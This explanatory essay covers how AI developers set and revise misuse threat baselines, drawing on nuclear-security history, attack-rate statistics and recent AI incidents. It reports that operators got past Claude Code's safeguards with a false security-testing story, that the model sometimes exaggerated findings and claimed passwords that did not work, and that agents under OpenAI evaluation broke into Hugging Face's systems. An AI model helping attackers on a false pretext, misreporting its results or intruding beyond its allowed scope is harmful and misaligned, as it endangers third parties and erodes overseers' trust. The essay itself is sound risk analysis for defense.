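The calculation needs a value for p, which cannot be estimated from the historical record. Even if the technology never changed, showing with 95% confidence that the annual chance of an attack is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one. A developer that wants to release a model can therefore choose 0.05% and a critic can choose 0.5%, and neither can prove the other wrong.

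Averaging the estimates does not remove the problem. Suppose a developer thinks p is probably 0.01% but gives a one-in-ten chance to experts who put it at 1%. The average is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

This is just above the break-even value, so the developer should adopt the strict baseline even though it thinks the pessimists are probably wrong. That is reasonable if the experts have good evidence, but otherwise the result depends on an extreme guess.

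Some decision theorists avoid probabilities by choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The table assumes that the strict baseline prevents all of L.

| Choice | Regret if the strong actor acts | Regret if the strong actor does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Strict baseline | 0 | C |
| Lenient baseline | L − C | 0 |

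If L is 1,000C, the largest possible regret is C for the strict baseline and 999C for the lenient one, so the rule selects the strict baseline. It does so whenever L is greater than 2C.

This rule is useful when the loss is enormous and nobody can defend an estimate of p, but it fails when p is known to be tiny. If p were one in a billion, the developer would pay C to avoid an expected loss of one millionth of C. The rule also doesn't help a developer that faces twenty possible threats but can afford only five strict evaluations, because it requires a strict evaluation for all twenty. Even rough probabilities would help the developer choose which five to evaluate.

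The rule's choice also depends on which disasters people include in the table, so either side could change the result by adding a worse one. Suppose the restrictions might prevent researchers from using the model to contain a natural epidemic, at a loss of 2,000C. The largest regret from the strict baseline would then be about 2,000C, and the rule would select the lenient one.

A more practical method is to calculate the break-even chance that the strong actor will act, then check whether the evidence rules out a higher one. If L is five times C, the break-even chance is 20%, and a developer could often show that the true chance is lower. If L is 1,000 times C, the break-even chance is 0.1%, and the developer usually won't be able to show that the true chance is lower if the actor has known motives and resources. The developer should then adopt the strict baseline, or reduce L by limiting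 who can use the model.

Limited access also gives the developer time to learn before it makes a larger commitment. It can widen access to a hosted model in stages and reconsider p at each one, but it loses that opportunity once it releases a model's weights. Z.ai sensibly gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights. A longer trial would have given those partners more time to discover what better elicitation could achieve.

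## How the baseline should change after a serious incident

A developer that reviews its threat baseline every six months may have to do so sooner if someone uses a model in a serious attack. Such an incident usually bears on only one or two of the baseline's assumptions. Customers, politicians and staff will want an immediate response, and the simplest one is to assume a stronger attacker throughout the baseline. Evaluators who do this will restrict legitimate users without good reason, and may still overlook the weakness that the attacker exploited.

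### Sorting what an incident reveals

Investigators can learn four kinds of thing from an incident, and each calls for a change to a different part of the baseline.

| What investigators learn | Invented example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Models can do more than evaluators thought | An agent completes a type of attack that it had failed in tests | Elicitation, and the safety margin below the threshold |
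| An actor wants to do something that evaluators thought it would avoid | A political movement that had avoided mass killing attempts a chemical attack | The list of actors, and how often each is likely to try |
| Actors can reach more than evaluators assumed | A thief publishes a model's weights | Assumed access, and the counterfactual baseline for later models |
| A safeguard failed | Attackers share a reliable way past a filter | How much protection evaluators credit to that safeguard |

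The most harmful incidents are not always the most informative. A failed attack may require a large revision to the baseline if its method was new, even though an attack that killed many people by a familiar method may require none. Investigators also have to establish what the model contributed, because an attack in which the bomber used a chatbot only to check train times gives evaluators no reason to change their view of models.

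Stolen weights also raise the counterfactual baseline, so a developer that relied only on the marginal approach could find it easier to release a dangerous model after an incident than before.

### The nuclear revision after 1993

US nuclear regulators have faced the same problem with their design basis threat, which describes the attacker a plant must be able to defend against. By 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had revised the description for power plants twice in response to changes in the threat, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

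The first revision followed two events in February 1993. A man drove a car through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and terrorists exploded a van bomb beneath the World Trade Center in New York. The driver had no explosives, so his intrusion showed only that a vehicle could get past the barriers. The bombing showed that terrorists were able and willing to use a large vehicle bomb in the United States.

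In February 1993, an intruder drove through a gate at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant without causing serious harm, and terrorists set off a vehicle bomb at the World Trade Center. Nobody had attacked a nuclear plant with a vehicle bomb, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the two events together and added vehicle bombs to the design basis threat in a rule published about 18 months later, in August 1994. AI evaluators could use the same reasoning to update their threat baseline after a harmless safeguard failure and a serious attack elsewhere.

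### The nuclear revision after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC first issued orders that tightened access to plants, set minimum training for guards and limited their working hours. It took much longer to revise its assumptions about the attacker.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2003 | NRC staff send a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and affected states |
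| April 2003 | The commissioners approve the revised design basis threat |
| April 2004 | Deadline for plants to submit new security plans |
| October 2004 | Deadline for plants to carry out those plans |
| November 2005 | The NRC has tested 20 of 65 sites with mock attacks |

Plants therefore had just over three years from the attacks to meet the new standard, and the NRC did not expect to finish the first round of mock attacks until 2007. The industry said it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements since September 2001, or about $18 million per site.

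The revised baseline included more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. The exact figures are secret. NRC staff chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a higher number but thought the authorities would be more likely to discover a larger group before it could act.

The staff had begun developing a method for such choices in 1999, before the attacks. They asked what kind of group had demonstrated a capability, how often it had been demonstrated, how stable the country was and how well guarded the target was. AI evaluators could ask similar questions before deciding that an incident in one country or industry applies to their own model.

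### Objections and omissions

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the assumption that a violent insider might take part. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It also argued that some of these threats resembled an "enemy of the United States", which plants are not required to defend against. That exemption dates from 1967, when officials feared that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida.

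NRC staff then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons, but kept the violent insider. The commissioners removed two more weapons, although one had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. They also let plants reduce the assumed insider threat by screening and monitoring their employees.

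NRC officials told GAO that further analysis of intelligence explained the staff's changes. GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what a private guard force can reasonably handle, but criticised them for setting no explicit criteria. It also thought the process made it look as if industry had influenced the threat assessment. Danielle Brian, head of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further and called the influence inappropriate in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*.

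Because the NRC wanted to move quickly, the same threat assessment staff had analysed the intelligence and collected the industry's comments at the same time. The hurry after an attack therefore helped create the problem. GAO recommended that a different office collect the comments. An AI developer could similarly separate the people who estimate what attackers can do from those who negotiate what the company can afford.

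The revised description left out attacks from the air, even though the September attackers had used aircraft. NRC staff had found that terrorists seldom infiltrated fixed sites by air, and the commissioners considered defence against airborne attacks mainly the federal government's job. Plants still had to prepare measures to limit the damage from such an attack. This division of labour may have been sensible, but it meant a plant could meet the standard without being able to stop the kind of attack that had prompted the revision.

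Critics still saw the nature of the design basis threat as a fundamental problem (Congressional Research Service, 2008). In 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise its rules within 18 months and to consider 12 factors, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant's operations. The NRC's proposed changes included several teams entering from different points, attackers willing to die, and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Some of these were already in the secret 2003 version. The final rule was due in May 2007, more than five and a half years after the September 11 attacks.

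One commissioner had suggested a better way to handle objections about cost. He supported including the larger vehicle bomb in the threat description, with exemptions for sites that lacked the land to keep vehicles at a safe distance. The description would then have covered the attacker, and the exemptions would have recorded where the defences fell short. An AI developer that cannot afford to defend against a certain actor could likewise keep that actor in its baseline and publish where its defences fall short.

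### The anthrax letters

In October 2001, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The letters included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great". According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the letters seemed to show that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction in the United States, and they influenced President Bush's view of the threat.

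The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher, was solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. It did not accuse him publicly until 2008, after his death, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, the letters were evidence of what a skilled insider with access to secure laboratories could do, and provided almost no information about the abilities of foreign terrorists.

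By 2008, the United States had been at war in Iraq for five years, partly because officials feared that Saddam Hussein might give such weapons to al-Qaida. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*, which republished the journal's account. In the following two decades, terrorists produced only fairly crude weapons of this kind.

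The letters were only one influence on that decision. Senior officials were already preoccupied with states such as Iraq, as the Combating Terrorism Center notes, and they relied on false claims from defectors. Still, the case shows how easily people can blame an unsolved attack on a threat they already fear. In late 2001, an analyst could have written two provisional profiles, one for a foreign group and one for a laboratory insider, and waited for evidence before dropping either.

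AI developers could face similar uncertainty after a biological attack, since investigators might need years to learn whether the attacker was a novice or a trained scientist. Developers would probably also face political pressure. In Breaking Defense, Brobst warns that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could add to public anxiety about the technology and cause serious trouble for its developers. Companies therefore have a reason to decide in advance how they will respond.

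The journal's account argues that AI and synthetic biology may now let terrorists create pathogens that earlier groups could not, so it does not conclude that fears of terrorism with advanced weapons are always exaggerated. Its argument rests partly on the fact that industry leaders, rather than politicians, are raising the alarm. But industry leaders have interests of their own, so evaluators should give more weight to trials and tests than to who is worried.

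### How far one event should move an estimate

Suppose evaluators think that a certain kind of attack happens 0.1 times a year on average, or once in ten years. They can express their uncertainty about this rate with a gamma distribution, which works as if they had already seen a certain number of events over a certain number of years. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the updated estimate is

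new rate = (earlier events + new events) ÷ (earlier years + new years)

If an estimate of 0.1 attacks a year rests on the equivalent of ten years of evidence, it counts as one attack in ten years. If one attack happens in the next year, the new rate is 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18 a year. If the estimate rests on 50 years of evidence, it counts as five attacks, and the same attack raises the rate to 6 ÷ 51, or 0.12 a year.

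| Evidence behind the estimate | Rate before | After a year with one attack | After a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The number of years depends on how relevant evaluators think the past still is. Those who think AI has removed the obstacles that held terrorists back should give old records little weight and therefore react strongly to a single attack, while those who think motives and practical difficulties still hold terrorists back should react much less. Evaluators can avoid arguing about this under pressure by choosing the number before an attack.

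A higher rate of attacks doesn't always justify a stricter baseline. The earlier rule favours the strict baseline when pL > C, so an attack changes the decision only if it raises p above C/L. If the possible loss is enormous, the developer should probably have adopted the strict baseline before the attack.

The formula also does not account for imitation. A widely reported attack may encourage others to try the same method, so the rate could rise for a while and then fall. Evaluators might therefore expect more attempts over the following months without assuming the increase is permanent.

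### Near misses and attacks that nobody detects

Counting only successful attacks leaves out information from failed ones. Suppose evaluators expect 0.5 serious attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success, which again gives 0.1 successful attacks a year. They base the expected number of attempts on ten years of evidence and the chance of success on ten past attempts. Four attempts then occur in one year, and all fail.

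| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 | 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2 ÷ 10 = 20% | 2 ÷ 14 = 14% |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.10 | 0.12 |

An evaluator who counted only successes would lower the estimate to 0.09 after the same year. The near misses raise the estimate slightly, because the evidence of more attempts outweighs the evidence that attempts tend to fail.

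The reason a plot failed also matters. If plotters spent months trying to grow bacteria and never managed it, evaluators have some evidence that laboratory skill is still an obstacle. If plotters had a working weapon and the police stopped them by chance, evaluators should treat the case almost like a successful attack.

Evaluators may not hear about some cases until years after they happen. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, in 2025 and early 2026 for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). They told her that the group had used leading AI models since 2023, including to operate captured weapons, make its bombs deadlier and study attacks that had failed. These personal accounts do not establish how many more people died as a result. But an evaluator writing a baseline in 2024 from published cases would not have known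 about this use.

A year without a known AI-assisted attack is less reassuring if investigators can miss attacks. If they recognised only one in four, and the prior evidence covered ten years, such a year would lower the estimate from 0.1 to only 0.098. If they recognised every attack, it would fall to 0.091. Better detection can also make misuse appear to rise, as it may have among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned.

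### GTG-1002 and the criticisms of Anthropic's report

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. It estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions in each operation. The operators had claimed to be security professionals carrying out legitimate tests.

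Outside security researchers criticised the report for containing no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could use to check Anthropic's account or look for the same intruders. They also pointed out that the group relied largely on widely available hacking tools. Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

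The campaign is good evidence of a failed safeguard, since a false story was enough to get the model's help. Evaluators should therefore assume that attackers will lie about their purpose. The campaign also shows that a state-backed group was willing to use a commercial service even though the developer could monitor its activity, so evaluators should include such actors even when they test a hosted model with ordinary access.

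The campaign is weaker evidence about uplift. A model can do 90% of the work in an operation that skilled hackers could have completed anyway, perhaps more slowly. Nobody has compared the group's results with what it would have achieved without Claude, so evaluators can use the campaign, like the records of banned accounts, to design tests but not to measure how much the model helped.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's response

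In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach shows that AI agents can break into a real company's systems, not only simulated networks, and that OpenAI's controls on its own testing were inadequate. No malicious user directed the agents, so the breach gives evaluators no reason to think that criminals or states have become more eager to attack.

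Commentators disagree about how to describe the agents' behaviour. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition, but accepts that criminals, governments and other groups could do great damage with such tools. Evaluators can set a misuse baseline without settling whether the agents acted of their own volition. They need to know whether a person could direct similar agents at a chosen target, and what models, tools and computing power that person would need. An intrusion by agents inside a leading AI company doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could arrange one.

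In response to the breach, OpenAI decided in August to revise its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin reported. No new version appears to have come out by early October.

OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level was separate from the breach. On 7 August, OpenAI said the finding was based on internal evaluations over the previous few days and on expert assessments, and that Astra had played no part in the breach. A model can also reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

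The company responded by tightening security for the model and its weights and monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent, including training and evaluation. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also promised to recommend controls to outside organisations that run risky tests. These steps mainly restrict what Astra can do and who can access it, and they do not require OpenAI to assume a different attacker.

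OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. If agents running on models at that level could break into a real company, OpenAI should check whether its tests had underestimated them. A revised framework could require the company to rerun its evaluations whenever a model does something in practice that it failed to do in a test.

### Imagining the first major attack in advance

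Developers can do some of this work before an attack by holding a pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that something has gone wrong and ask how it happened. In October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* at Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It outlines two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

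In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper described research that defines a major event as a terrorist incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The researchers took these thresholds from definitions in AI laws. Casper expects the model behind such an event to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. He thinks there will be credible risks within months or a year or two, if there aren't already.

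This forecast covers almost every model except well-protected closed ones, so it is less specific than it first appears. It is still useful, because a successful attack using a well-protected closed model would prove it wrong. But someone has to define "well-protected" before an attack happens, because afterward any safeguard that the attacker got past will look poor.

Casper's recommendations for closed models combine several layers of protection:

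- filter much of the hazardous biological research out of the training data;
- train the model against a very large number of automated attempts to get past its refusals;
- monitor what users ask, what the model answers and what it does over a whole task;
- watch for users who repeatedly ask about biological hazards, and restrict them.

Casper considers these measures strong in combination, though not perfect, and accepts that they make a model less useful for some legitimate research. Developers of open-weight models have far fewer reliable options. Casper says anyone can find about 15,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face, and that further training to remove safeguards or improve harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. He expects open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

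The Belfer definition would be a poor rule for deciding when to revise a baseline. Neither GTG-1002's campaign nor the Hugging Face breach is reported to have come close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but evaluators can learn from both. A developer that waited for a major event would revise its baseline only after harm on that scale, perhaps caused through a weakness that smaller incidents had already exposed.

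### Three rules for revising a baseline

Some people would tighten the baseline immediately after an incident and set a date on which the change expires. The developer might assume a stronger attacker for 90 days, for instance, and return to the old assumption unless evaluators find evidence for keeping the new one. This rule is useful while nobody knows who the attacker was. But officials who fear blame may keep renewing the stricter baseline without evidence. For an open-weight model, the developer should have to decide whether to release the weights when the change expires, rather than release them automatically.

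A developer could instead revise its baseline only at scheduled reviews. This would give investigators time to establish the facts and keep results comparable between reviews, but it would also delay the response to an incident. If reviews took place every six months, the average delay would be three months, and attackers can reuse a successful method long before then. When the NRC's commissioners approved the 2003 revision, they said they expected a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adjust. But NRC staff reported changes in the threat to the commissioners promptly, as well as twice a year.

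Developers or governments can also agree in advance which events will trigger a revision of the baseline. A company then has less room to reinterpret an inconvenient incident, and can respond without first debating whether to. Choosing the trigger is difficult. The table shows how often a simple count of attacks would trigger a revision, assuming that attacks happen independently.

| True rate of attacks | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least two in a year |
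|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 a year | 39% | 9% |

Revising the baseline only after two attacks in a year would rarely cause a false alarm, but it would miss a fivefold rise in the attack rate 91% of the time. A trigger of one attack is more sensitive, but it still requires an attack. Capability tests, failed safeguards and near misses make better triggers because they can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

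The US government has begun to use triggers of this kind. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directs agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to decide at what level a model should receive a special designation. It also notes that the government appears to have no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

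According to Juelich, GAO reported in November 2026 that its investigators had obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok during an audit. A developer could treat such a result as a reason to review its safeguards, even though nobody had carried out the plans.

A trigger is useful only if someone has both the power and the motive to act on it. In August 2026, two House members, one from each party, proposed stronger powers in the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report incidents and would create an emergency shutdown authority. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi objects that one Commerce Department official would control enforcement, and that the states could not act if that official chose not to.

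These rules work best in combination. When an incident meets a trigger agreed in advance, the developer should temporarily restrict hosted models and delay any release of open weights. It should then sort the evidence, make lasting changes at a review, and set a fixed date by which the temporary restrictions lapse or become permanent. Incidents that nobody foresaw will not match any trigger, so an independent reviewer should also be able to call for an early review.

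### When a baseline may be relaxed

A period without attacks is weak evidence for relaxing a baseline. In the earlier example, the estimated rate rose from 0.1 to either 0.18 or 0.12 after one attack. Either estimate would return to 0.1 only after nine more years without an attack, or longer if some attacks went undetected. No AI developer can wait that long, so evaluators need direct evidence that the reason for the stricter assumption no longer applies.

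Evaluators should rarely relax an assumption about capability, because attackers will keep using a method that works. The main exception is a mistake in the original finding. For example, if investigators established that GTG-1002's operators had done most of the work Anthropic attributed to its model, evaluators could reconsider what they had learned about AI from the campaign.

Assumptions about intention can change when investigators identify a different culprit, as the FBI did in the anthrax case, or when a group breaks up. Assumptions about access can change if a developer withdraws a hosted model and no one has copied its weights. If a safeguard failed, the developer can rely on it again once the repaired version has withstood attacks by independent testers with at least as much skill and time as the original attackers.

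The cost of safeguards is not a reason to remove an actor from the baseline, because later evaluators may take the omission as evidence that the threat is gone.
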